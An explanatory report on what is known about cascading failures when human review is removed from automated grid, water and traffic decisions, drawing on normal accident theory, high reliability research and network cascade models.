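# Removing human review from automated infrastructure decisions: what is known about cascading failures

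## What human review is, and which infrastructure decisions still have it

Electric grids, water networks and traffic signals run largely on automatic control. Software and electrical devices open switches, start pumps, change signal timings and raise or lower the output of power stations, often with nobody watching. People design these systems, watch some of them and approve some of their decisions. Human review is any step at which a person can check an automated decision. It matters because infrastructure tends to fail in cascades (also called cascading failures), in which one failure shifts load or removes a service and so causes the next.

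Utilities are now adding artificial intelligence to this older automation. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. How far this has already happened depends on the type of decision, because many decisions never had a human reviewer.

### The steps of one decision

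Suppose a transmission line is carrying more power than its rating allows. An automated response has five steps. Sensors measure the flow. A program decides on a remedy, such as reducing output at a power station at one end of the line and raising it at a station at the other. A person or software approves the remedy. The control system sends both stations new targets. Finally, it checks whether the flow has fallen, and the cycle repeats.

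Control-room operators follow much the same loop in their own work. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American utilities, divides it into sense-making, decision-making and action-taking, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, software executive Khuhro's account of a 2026 engineering panel. Human review takes three forms, one for each place where a person can enter the loop.

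Under approval before action, the system proposes an action but can't take it until a person approves. eGridGPT, a research tool from the US national energy laboratory NREL, works this way. A language model analyses the operating procedures and suggests an action, the tool tests it in a physics-based simulation of the grid, and the operators decide whether to adjust the real grid.

Under supervision with power to stop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. One example is automatic generation control, the program that sends power stations new output targets every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady. Operators don't approve each signal, but if they see the program malfunction, they can suspend it and direct the stations by hand.

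In review after action, a person examines decisions that the system has already carried out and corrects the rules for later ones. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electric load, has a team that checks the results of its real-time market. Every five minutes, a dispatch program sets the output of each power station, and prices follow from the result. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), most pricing anomalies came from errors in the program's input data, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months, which at one run every five minutes is more than 50,000 runs.

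The three forms differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. An inattentive reviewer blocks the remedy if approval is required before action, but lets mistakes through if the role is only to supervise. An approval step therefore guards against wrong actions but can delay right ones, and delay can also be dangerous when a line is overloaded. The Texas anomalies also point to a weakness that changing when the review happens will not fix. A proposal based on a wrong measurement may look sensible, and a reviewer who sees only the proposal has little reason to reject it.

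### Cascades and the time a reviewer has

If nobody reduces the load on the overloaded line, it heats up, stretches and sags, perhaps into a tree. Protective equipment then disconnects it. The power it carried moves at once to the remaining lines and may overload one of them. The physics of the network, not an operator, determines how much each line takes.

Large cascades often have two phases. In the slow phase, which lasts minutes or hours, components fail one at a time. In the fast phase, each failure overloads several other components, and failures spread out of control within seconds or minutes. A reviewer has only the time between a disturbance and the next failure to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Half an hour is long enough to telephone a neighbouring control room, but two seconds is too short for a person to do anything. The sociologist Charles Perrow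 called this lack of slack or time between linked parts "tight coupling", and used "interactive complexity" for systems whose parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see.

Cascades can also cross from one infrastructure to another. Two infrastructures are interdependent if each needs the other's output, as when water pumps need power and power stations need cooling water. Pendleton and colleagues extend this to AI, which utilities use to manage the grid and which runs in data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. A control room that relies on a model in a distant data centre could therefore lose the model during the emergency it was meant to help with. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an AI tool for control-room alarms that runs on the premises, which removes that particular dependency.

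### Who or what decides at each time scale

The time available for a decision largely determines which form of review is possible, so the table below sorts infrastructure decisions by speed. The ranges are typical, and practice varies between operators. A staged rollout, listed in the row for software releases, applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it further only if nothing breaks.

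| Time scale | Decision | Who or what decides | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Disconnecting a short-circuited line | Protective relay | Chooses the settings beforehand, examines the event afterwards |
| Seconds | Holding grid frequency steady | Power-station controllers and automatic generation control | Watches, and can suspend the central program |
| Minutes | Sharing output among power stations | Dispatch software | Watches, and can override |
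| Minutes | Switching lines in or out in an emergency | Control-room operator | Makes the decision |
| Minutes to hours | Pump schedules and traffic-signal plans | Timers, optimisation software or staff | Anything from approval to review afterwards |
| Hours to days | Software releases | Engineers and release software | Approves the change, or watches a staged rollout |
| Days to months | Taking equipment out for maintenance | Grid operator's staff | Approves the request |

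The decisions in the first row never had a human reviewer for automation to remove. A relay on a high-voltage line typically has to detect a short circuit and get it disconnected within about a tenth of a second, before an operator could read the alarm. Much the same is true of the second row, where a person can supervise the controllers but could never have approved each signal individually.

People shape the fast decisions in advance. Engineers calculate a relay's settings long before a fault, and colleagues have time to check the calculation. When the relay acts, it carries out that earlier decision, which belongs at the slow end of the table. An error in the settings can go unnoticed until a disturbance triggers the relay, when it is too late to ask anyone. If a utility handed the calculation to software and dropped the check, its safety would change considerably, even though the first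 row of the table would look the same.

New kinds of electricity demand are adding to the work that must be done fastest. A data centre's demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to an AZoM article on a partnership between the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services to test AI tools for grid operators. In the article, PNNL engineer Todd Hay argues that people cannot work at that speed and so need automated tools, including ones that sort information for a human to decide on. He is right about the speed, but sorting the information still leaves a human decision that takes longer than tens of milliseconds. Automatic equipment has to absorb the swing, and operators can contribute only what they arranged in advance, such as spare generating capacity or a limit on how fast the data centre may change its demand.

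The dispute about removing human review therefore concerns the slower rows of the table, which cover most of a grid operator's day. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from NLR (formerly NREL), divides that day into day-ahead scheduling, dispatch within the day, and emergency operation to return an abnormal grid to normal.

Even in day-ahead planning, software did much of the deciding before the recent wave of AI. *Wanted* (Behr, 2021) describes how the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which serves 42 million people in the central United States and Manitoba, chose the power stations for the following day. Its program took about two hours to select among 6,726 generating plants for every hour while staying within roughly 15,000 transmission network limits. PNNL and its partners were developing a replacement that would need 20 minutes or less. A person can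 look over such a schedule and question what seems odd, but cannot rework it, so human review was already only partial even when decisions were not urgent.

### How far AI has gone in grid control rooms

The broadest figures come from a survey by the International Energy Agency. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the results. Of the grid operators in the survey, 70% reported using AI for asset management and planning, and 23% in daily operations. Operators were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software in an advisory role. The 23% is not a measure of automatic control, since CSIS's example of a daily operation is load forecasting, which is advisory. CSIS judged that AI tools for the grid were still at the pilot stage in the United States.

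Owners of power lines and power stations must ask the California Independent System Operator before they take equipment out of service, and its staff verify every request. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work for the operator, write that requests could technically go straight to downstream systems, but that skipping validation could endanger reliability. In 2025 the operator was testing a language-model tool from the software company OATI to flag anomalies in the requests and recommend next steps. The tool was only to advise, with human operators keeping final authority.

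By mid-2026 the tool was in production, according to Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, which sells it. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, or less than a second each, so the results are ready when the human reviewers start work. Khuhro estimates that reviewing each day of outages takes about 40 analyst-hours. With some 700 new requests arriving daily, that comes to three or four minutes of human attention per request. Some of the product's software agents are labelled "autonomous", but on their own they only analyse, monitor and advise.

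The California tool advises, and a human must still approve an action before it is taken, but it is harder to tell how much review happens in practice. Khuhro reports the tool's speed but not how many faulty requests it passes as sound. When someone asked the panel how to test for events that a model misses, part of the answer was that the human in the loop provides a second line of defence. That is true only if analysts still read the requests that the tool did not flag. If they save time by reading only the flagged requests, the software decides all the others, even if the procedure gives a human final authority.

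In Texas, the tools are less directly involved in controlling the grid. By August 2025, ERCOT was using two machine-learning forecasters, one for the charge in the grid's batteries and one for the demand of large flexible consumers. Both update hourly and forecast from two hours to a week ahead. A tool to find the pricing anomalies sooner was still in development. Using language models to recommend emergency measures, including load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid), was only an idea. ERCOT attributed the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining how such models reach their results.

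A project at the utility National Grid fits the same pattern. The vendor, Air Space Intelligence (2026), announced software that will generate and compare millions of planning scenarios without human direction, then give its recommendations to planners and operators.

AI that acts without anyone's approval is easier to find outside the control room. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that shift consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until evening. Nobody reviews the individual adjustments, which are tiny but together large enough to affect the grid. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.

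RAND also reports that in thousands of simulations of a power grid, overall performance began to decline as more operators acquired AI, because operators without it struggled to interpret and respond to the unexpected actions of those who had it. No control room has reported this effect, but the simulations suggest that software a reviewer neither owns nor supervises can make the reviewer's job harder.

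Control rooms have been about as cautious as the industry predicted. In 2021 EPRI's director of AI, Jeremy Renshaw, told Behr that widespread adoption was five to fifteen years away, and that it was very optimistic to hope the industry would be ready within five years to let AI make split-second decisions in emergencies. Five years later, the Californian tool checks maintenance requests overnight. EPRI has begun work on a common risk framework that will include levels of autonomy for grid AI, with more than 25 organisations taking part, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

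Most of these accounts come from the companies that sell the tools or the organisations that use them, and regulators have only begun to ask for more information. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, petitioned his state's utility regulator for an inquiry that would cover each AI system and the level of human oversight over it. He said utilities there were certainly using AI but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

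## Normal accident theory and its critics

Charles Perrow developed his theory from a paper he wrote for the President's Commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, updated in 1999, he concluded that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident however carefully people run them. If he was right, human review may make cascades in those systems rarer or smaller but cannot rule them out. He also gave reasons why review may sometimes make cascades worse.

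### The argument

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Designers know this and add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most single failures. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone has worked out what is happening.

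The result is a "system accident" or "normal accident". Perrow stresses in *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, that such accidents are rare. He calls them normal because the possibility of one is an inescapable part of the system. Component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to another in a sequence that engineers had anticipated, are far more common, and Perrow thinks people could prevent them.

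A system accident therefore needs both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity comes from parts that sit close together, serve several subsystems at once or feed back into one another, and from instruments that measure conditions only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex because a fault in the shared equipment disturbs both processes, and operators must work out the cause from two sets of symptoms. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a stoppage affects the next station in an obvious way. Tight coupling comes from processes that cannot be delayed, steps that must follow a fixed order, and a lack of spare supplies, equipment or staff.

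Perrow placed systems on a chart with these properties as its axes, which gives four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear and chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

A linear system can still be dangerous. Engineers can understand how a dam fails, but they may not be able to stop the failure, which can kill thousands.

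Perrow's chart also includes power grids. *Keeping the Lights On* (Brown, 2018) explains that grids are tightly coupled by Perrow's definition because producers must generate electricity at the moment consumers use it, and storing it is rarely cost-effective. Their complexity is more debatable. Engineers can calculate how an overload will move from one line to the next, but it may coincide with a wrong relay setting and a failed alarm, a combination nobody will have calculated. Whether grids are complex matters for human review because Perrow thought that complex systems such as nuclear plants need a different kind of control from less complex ones such as dams.

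### Three Mile Island

The accident began on 28 March 1979 in the circuit that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. According to Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course review of the book, perhaps a cup of water leaked through some seals and caused a false signal that stopped two pumps. Emergency pumps started, but valves that had been shut since maintenance two days earlier blocked the water. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept giving off heat, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve. The valve should have closed again once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent.

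All this took thirteen seconds. The relief valve then stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the reactor's cooling water.

At Three Mile Island, high-pressure pumps came on to flood the core, and the operators cut them back. That made the accident worse, and the President's Commission named the operators' actions as the major cause. Perrow disagreed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). No instrument showed the water level in the core. The operators could see that another vessel, the pressuriser, was filling up, which they had been trained to prevent. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. Perrow called such mistakes "retrospective errors" because they count as errors only after someone has understood the accident. Consultants to the nuclear regulator also blamed the equipment,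 the presentation of information, the procedures and the training.

The time to respond was short because of the reactor's design. Perrow notes that its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other firms' designs. In return, the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved the owner expensive downtime.

People also stopped the accident from becoming worse. More than half the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest. Ohio University offers a likely reason why the operators on duty had missed the problem. People under pressure adopt a tentative explanation, act on it, and forget that it was tentative. A newcomer has no earlier explanation to give up. This suggests that a human reviewer who has watched a situation develop may judge it less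 well than one who comes to it fresh, though few cascades leave two hours to bring in someone new.

Review after the fact had already failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the same pumps after the same type of valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and proposed warning every plant with this equipment. His colleagues supported the warning, but it stalled in another department for months, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. The new instructions then proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them, and the experts returned to instructions closer to the old ones.

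### Why safety devices can cause accidents

Perrow argued that adding a safeguard, the usual response to an accident, also adds a part that can fail and disturb the parts around it. The plant at Three Mile Island had introduced the misleading light as an improvement after an earlier failure of the same valve. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety committee insisted on adding some pieces of sheet metal, which never appeared on the blueprints. The coolant tore one loose and carried it to a spot where it blocked the flow, and some of the fuel melted.

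Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the officials who approved its cold-weather launch relied on a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed. The first seal's failure led the second to fail too, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) recount in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

A human reviewer is also a backup and has the same two weaknesses. One wrong measurement can mislead both the reviewer and the software. If engineers know that somebody will check the software's proposals, they may also test the software less thoroughly.

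Leveson and colleagues accept that redundancy makes systems more complex and encourages risk-taking, but they do not think this makes accidents inevitable. They argue that duplicate parts protect against random failures but do little against design errors. Engineers have other methods, such as removing a hazard or simplifying the system, which usually cost less and work better. Perrow's argument is therefore a good reason not to keep adding redundant checks, but it does not show that every safety measure adds complexity.

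### The centralisation dilemma

What Perrow's theory implies for human review is clearest in his account of who should make decisions.

In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and in a fixed order, leaving no time to consult and little room to improvise. Only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system, so they should work out the responses in advance, and everyone else should carry them out. In an interactively complex system, the danger is an unexpected combination of small failures. No response planned in advance will fit it, and only the operators closest to the equipment can work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to investigate and improvise.

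Central control suits a dam, while a university can leave most decisions to its departments. A nuclear plant needs both central control and local decision-making, but Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to combine them in one system. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, which designers and managers tend to prefer. But he also saw advantages in immediate central responses, and he found no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

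Automation belongs on the centralised side of this dilemma, even when the device is local, like the relay beside a power line. When a utility replaces an operator's approval with software, it moves the decision from the person on the spot to the software's designers. The utility gains speed and consistency but loses the chance that a person will notice something the designers never considered.

Perrow's preferred redesign was to divide systems into modules. *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) describes how this keeps a failure in one part from cascading through the rest, and *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999) proposes separate units joined by monitored links. The links would be a sensible place for a human reviewer, because people have more time to respond when a disturbance has to cross a boundary.

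Hydro-Québec may be an example. According to *Managing Current Complexity* (Macdonald, Oldreive and Pegolo, 2012), the utility spent about $3 billion on its grid after an ice storm in 1998 and made it more self-sufficient. During the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America, Québec kept its power and could send 1,000 megawatts to its neighbours. The authors credit the lessons of the storm, though we can't tell from a single grid how much the changes helped.

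Perrow later decided that infrastructures were less tightly coupled to one another than many people had thought. When computer dates changed to the year 2000, failures occurred in many power plants and traffic lights, but each stayed isolated. Perrow partly credited earlier testing and people watching for trouble. He concluded that his theory best suited single, hard-wired systems. Applying it to power, water and traffic together therefore requires evidence that they are tightly coupled to one another.

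### High reliability theory

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick were more optimistic. They and their colleagues studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the control rooms of an electricity grid. These "high reliability organisations", as the researchers called them, had skilled staff who constantly looked for signs of failure and distrusted simple explanations. In a crisis, authority passed to the front-line workers who understood the problem, and they sometimes had to break an unsuitable rule to keep the system safe.

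High reliability research suggests that an organisation can resolve Perrow's dilemma by switching between centralised and decentralised authority, rather than having both at once. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the "different authority structures for normal, high tempo, and emergency times" that these researchers observed. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but even its lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. A grid control room could likewise leave routine decisions to software and return authority to its operators when something unfamiliar happens. This only works if someone recognises in time that the situation is unfamiliar, which the staff at Three Mile Island failed to do.

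Leveson and colleagues doubt that the findings of high reliability research apply widely. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether less successful ones followed the same practices. These organisations also had unusual advantages, including stable technology that the staff understood almost completely, and safety was often their main purpose. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. If that is right, high reliability research shows that people do well when they have enough time and knowledge, which Perrow would not have disputed, but it is weaker evidence of how an operator would do with two minutes and a misleading display.

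The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral source, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Sagan added that people in such organisations can consider only part of the relevant information, and that groups within them protect their own interests. As a result, training was ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. This is a particular problem for review after action, which depends on people reporting what went wrong.

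Sagan's record does not settle the dispute. No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues point out that his long list of near misses can be taken as evidence of either good luck or good defences. Deciding between the theories would require knowing how often similar near misses led to disaster elsewhere, and there are far too few cases for that.

### Can the theory be tested?

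The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made the broadest criticism. His paper *The limits of normal accident theory* argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, seems to be wrong in some crucial respects, and offers little help to policymakers. He also thinks the theory's concepts are so poorly defined that nobody can be sure what it covers. Hopkins says additions like Sagan's replace the theory instead of extending it.

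Perrow concedes much of the first charge. He did not regard Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* or Fukushima as normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each case. In 2012 he wrote that complexity and coupling had contributed to Fukushima and several other disasters but had not caused them. This leaves few clear examples, and Hopkins questioned even the central one in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). The long delay over the Davis-Besse warning certainly looks like a failure of management. Perrow answered that any organisation receives more warnings than it can act on, and that people can pick out the important one only afterwards.

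The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Perrow defined tight coupling as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted from his book in *When accidents are normal*), but he gave no way to measure it. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew they had accidents. If so, the chart cannot also explain those accidents. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* adds the criticism that a long period without accidents does not refute the theory, because a normal accident could still happen.

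Frederick Wolf tried to answer the charge with data, applying a statistical test to a whole class of high-risk plants in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Perrow welcomed this line of work and said that an earlier study by Wolf and Eli Berniker supported and even extended the theory. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997, comparing the resources available to each with its accidental releases of hazardous substances. He found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01), meaning that a result this strong would occur about once in a hundred tries if there were no real connection. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the industrial process.

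The result is useful, but it does not validate the theory as fully as the paper's title implies. Wolf counted releases of every kind, and many may have been component failures of the sort that Perrow considered preventable. Money also affects more than coupling, since a refinery with a tight budget may postpone maintenance or hire less experienced staff. The comparison therefore shows that resources and accidents are related, but not that a lack of slack is the reason. Wolf also did not compare plants with and without human review.

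### The systems-engineering objection

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow was wrong to classify whole industries by complexity and coupling. Two reactors can differ greatly in both, because engineers determine much of each through design. Three Mile Island supports this point, since other manufacturers' reactors gave operators several times as long to respond as the reactor there did.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that accident rates do not match Perrow's chart. Commercial aircraft are in the riskiest cell but rarely crash, while mining is in a safer cell and has always been dangerous. This objection is weaker than it looks because Perrow was trying to predict system accidents, and he expected mines to have plenty of ordinary component failures. But this defense requires investigators to decide whether an accident was foreseeable before they can count it as a system accident. Leveson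 and colleagues note that foreseeability is the only difference between Perrow's two types of accident.

Their own theory treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works. In 1999 the *Mars Polar Lander* crashed because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines. The legs and the software both performed as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

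On this account, a human operator and a program both need an accurate model of the system they control and information to keep that model up to date. Having two controllers creates another risk, because each may assume the other is dealing with the problem, or their actions may conflict.

Leveson and colleagues use aircraft landings to show when a person can safely intervene without seeing the whole system. A sailor who aborts a landing on a carrier needs no wider information, because there is little other traffic and flying on is almost always safe. A pilot who aborts at a busy airport may avoid one danger but come too close to a plane taking off from another runway. A supervisor with the power to stop an action is therefore most valuable when stopping is safe. Much of grid operation is more like the airport, since an operator who disconnects an overloaded line while seeing only one part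 of the grid may turn a local problem into a cascade.

### Predictions about removing the reviewer

None of these theories was designed to answer whether software should act without approval, but each implies something that later evidence could contradict.

If Perrow is right, the effect of removing human review depends on how tightly coupled and how complex the system is. In a tightly coupled but linear system, a utility should lose little by automating the response, and may gain speed. In a tightly coupled and complex system, automation will fail when faults combine in a way its designers did not foresee, but keeping a reviewer will not reliably help, because the reviewer won't understand the combination in time either. Perrow's theory also predicts that investigators will find operators who followed their training and made things worse. It would count against the theory if adding skilled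 reviewers to such a system made cascades much rarer without extra time or looser coupling.

High reliability theorists should expect the opposite result in that case. If they are right, removing experienced operators does the most damage in unfamiliar emergencies, when software has no suitable response and people can improvise one. Routine performance might not change, so a trial during normal operation could miss the harm. The theory would be weakened if well-trained crews with real authority and adequate time did no better than automatic responses in such emergencies.

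Leveson and colleagues would expect removing a reviewer to be dangerous when nothing else enforces the same safety limit, and harmless otherwise. They would expect reviewers to do best when they can see the whole system and have a safe action available. They would expect reviewers with only local information to start cascades as well as stop them. Evidence that such reviewers consistently stopped cascades would be hard to reconcile with this theory.

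Wolf's conclusion about budgets suggests that automating approval could add risk even if the software never made a worse decision than the person it replaced. A utility that automates approval to save time or money may also cut spare capacity and staff, or run its equipment closer to its limits, which would make the system more tightly coupled.

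## Models of how one failure spreads

Perrow described tight coupling but never measured it. Mathematical models quantify it by specifying details such as how much spare capacity a component has, where its load goes when it fails, and how soon the next component fails. Researchers can then calculate how far a failure will spread and, in some models, how much time there is to stop it. They disagree about whether connecting two infrastructures makes cascades worse, largely because they assume different things about what a connection does.

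### Three lines sharing a load

Suppose three identical power lines run from a power station to a city. Each carries 80 MW, within its rating of 100 MW, so the city receives 240 MW. One line trips, meaning its protective equipment disconnects it. The other two must now carry 120 MW each, which is above their rating, so they trip too and the city loses all its power.

Cutting 40 MW of the city's demand before either line tripped would have saved both, because the remaining 200 MW would have put each line at its 100 MW limit. The required cut grows with delay. If one of the two overloaded lines trips before anyone acts, the last line has to carry the full 240 MW, and saving it takes a cut of 140 MW.

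An operator would have time to approve the cut if the lines took 20 minutes to overheat, but not if relays disconnected them after two seconds. The operator could also have avoided the emergency by limiting the three lines to a total of 200 MW. Each would then carry about 67 MW, and any one could fail without overloading the others. This meets what engineers call the N-1 criterion, that a grid with N components should keep working after losing any one of them. Following the criterion lets people review the decision in advance, but it leaves capacity idle when nothing fails.

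A more general version of the example gives each part of a network a capacity of (1 + α) times its normal load, where α is called the tolerance. The three lines have a tolerance of 0.25 and would have needed 0.5 to prevent the cascade. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reviews what happens in larger networks where a few nodes have most of the connections. In these networks, a random failure seldom starts a cascade, but the failure of the most heavily loaded node does. Removing some lightly loaded nodes immediately after the first failure limits the damage, but removing too many causes damage itself, so there is a best number to remove.

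When a line in a real grid fails, its load spreads unequally over every available path according to each path's electrical properties, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, 2014). An operator who checks only the lines next to the failed one may therefore miss the next failure. *Interaction Graphs for Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Grids* (Nakarmi, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, 2019) surveys work that addresses this problem by replacing the map of wires with a graph linking components whose failures tend to follow one another in records or simulations.

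### How many failures follow from one

The power engineer Ian Dobson and his colleagues use a much simpler description, called a branching process. They ignore the layout of the grid and assume that each failure causes λ more on average. The first failure then causes λ others, those cause λ² between them, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

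If each failure causes an average of λ further failures, the expected total, including the first failure, is 5 when λ is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9, and 20 when it is 0.95. If λ is above 1, the chain may continue until nothing is left to fail.

When λ is close to 1, small changes in it therefore have a large effect on the average cascade size. A reviewer who prevented one in nine follow-on failures would lower λ from 0.9 to 0.8 and halve the average. A reviewer whose delays or mistakes raised λ from 0.9 to 0.95 would double it. Reviewers have less effect in either direction when λ is low. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3, for example, reduces the average only from about 1.7 failures to 1.4.

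Cascades also vary widely in length around the average. If the number of failures that each one causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of independent events) with a mean of 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the first failure, and a few very long ones bring the average up to 10 failures. Control room operators could work for years without seeing one of these long cascades, which matter most.

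The model's main advantage is that λ can be estimated from ordinary outage records. Suppose a utility records 100 line failures, of which 20 began separate events and 80 followed from earlier failures. Each failure led to 0.8 more on average, so λ is 0.8, and each event averaged five failures. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the method to count several kinds of damage together, including failed lines, disconnected demand and isolated substations.

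λ changes with conditions. In the three-line example, the first failure causes no others if the lines carry 65 MW each, but causes two if they carry 80 MW each. A value averaged over several years may be far too low for a hot afternoon with heavy demand. Dobson and colleagues argue in *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) that when data or computing power are too limited for an exact model, an approximate one is better than leaving cascades out altogether.

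The records come from grids that had human operators, so λ already reflects both the failures they prevented and the ones they caused. To isolate the effect of human review, a researcher would need to compare λ in similar conditions with and without review.

### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, analysed what happens when failures pass back and forth between two infrastructures. Their illustration was a set of power stations and the computers that control them. Each node in one network depends on one node in the other, and the reverse. A cascade proceeds as follows:

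1. A random share of the nodes in the first network fails, and so do their partners in the second.
2. In each network, nodes that have lost their connection to the largest surviving group fail as well.
3. The partners of those nodes fail, which may cut off still more nodes.
4. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

Suppose links are placed at random and each node has k of them on average. In a single network, a large connected group survives if more than 1/k of the nodes escape the initial failure. In the interdependent pair, the threshold is 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network breaks up only after losing 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

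The pair also collapses much more abruptly. Let p be the share of nodes that escape the initial failure and P the share still working at the end. In a single network,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the working group. A node in the interdependent pair needs such a link in both networks, so the term is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

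When P is small, squaring makes the right-hand side far smaller than P, so a small working group cannot sustain itself. With four links per node, the share of working nodes drops from about 31% just above the threshold to practically zero just below it. In a single network, by contrast, the working group shrinks gradually to nothing.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, a pair of interdependent networks is more fragile when its links are distributed more unequally. In a single network, by contrast, having a few highly connected hubs helps the network withstand random failures, because most failures miss the hubs. But in an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner in the other network and fail with it.

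Just below the threshold, the cascade passes through a long series of stages in which very little fails, and then the rest of the system fails quickly. Valdez and colleagues suggest that a collapse could be stopped with few resources during this plateau. Although the plateau resembles the slow phase of a blackout, the model's stages have no fixed duration. A hundred of them could take an afternoon or a second, so the plateau does not show that a person would have time to intervene.

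Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and his co-author Shlomo Havlin, warn in their review that the model "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system. In the model, any part disconnected from the largest group stops working. A region of a real grid can separate and keep running if it has enough power stations of its own, and engineers sometimes split a grid into such islands to stop a cascade. The model would count every island outside the largest group as failed.

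The random networks also decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly if enough nodes can work without a partner, for instance because they have batteries. But when researchers arranged both networks on a flat grid and let nodes depend on partners at any distance, the collapse stayed sudden however few nodes were interdependent. When every node depended on a partner no more than about eight grid squares away, the collapse under random failures was gradual. If this carries over to real systems, a control room's dependence on a distant data centre is riskier than a pump's dependence on the nearest substation.

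### When a connection lowers the risk

In Buldyrev's model, links between networks can transmit only failure. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011), links transmit load instead, so an overloaded network can pass its excess to another network.

One study used a "sandpile" model, in which grains of sand, representing load, fall on random nodes. A node topples when it holds as many grains as it has links, sending one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbours. The study joined two networks of 2,000 nodes and raised the share of nodes linked to the other network. As that share rose from almost nothing to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of one network fell by roughly 70%. Beyond that point, the chance rose again, because the other network sent back more load and each extra link added capacity that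 could feed a larger cascade.

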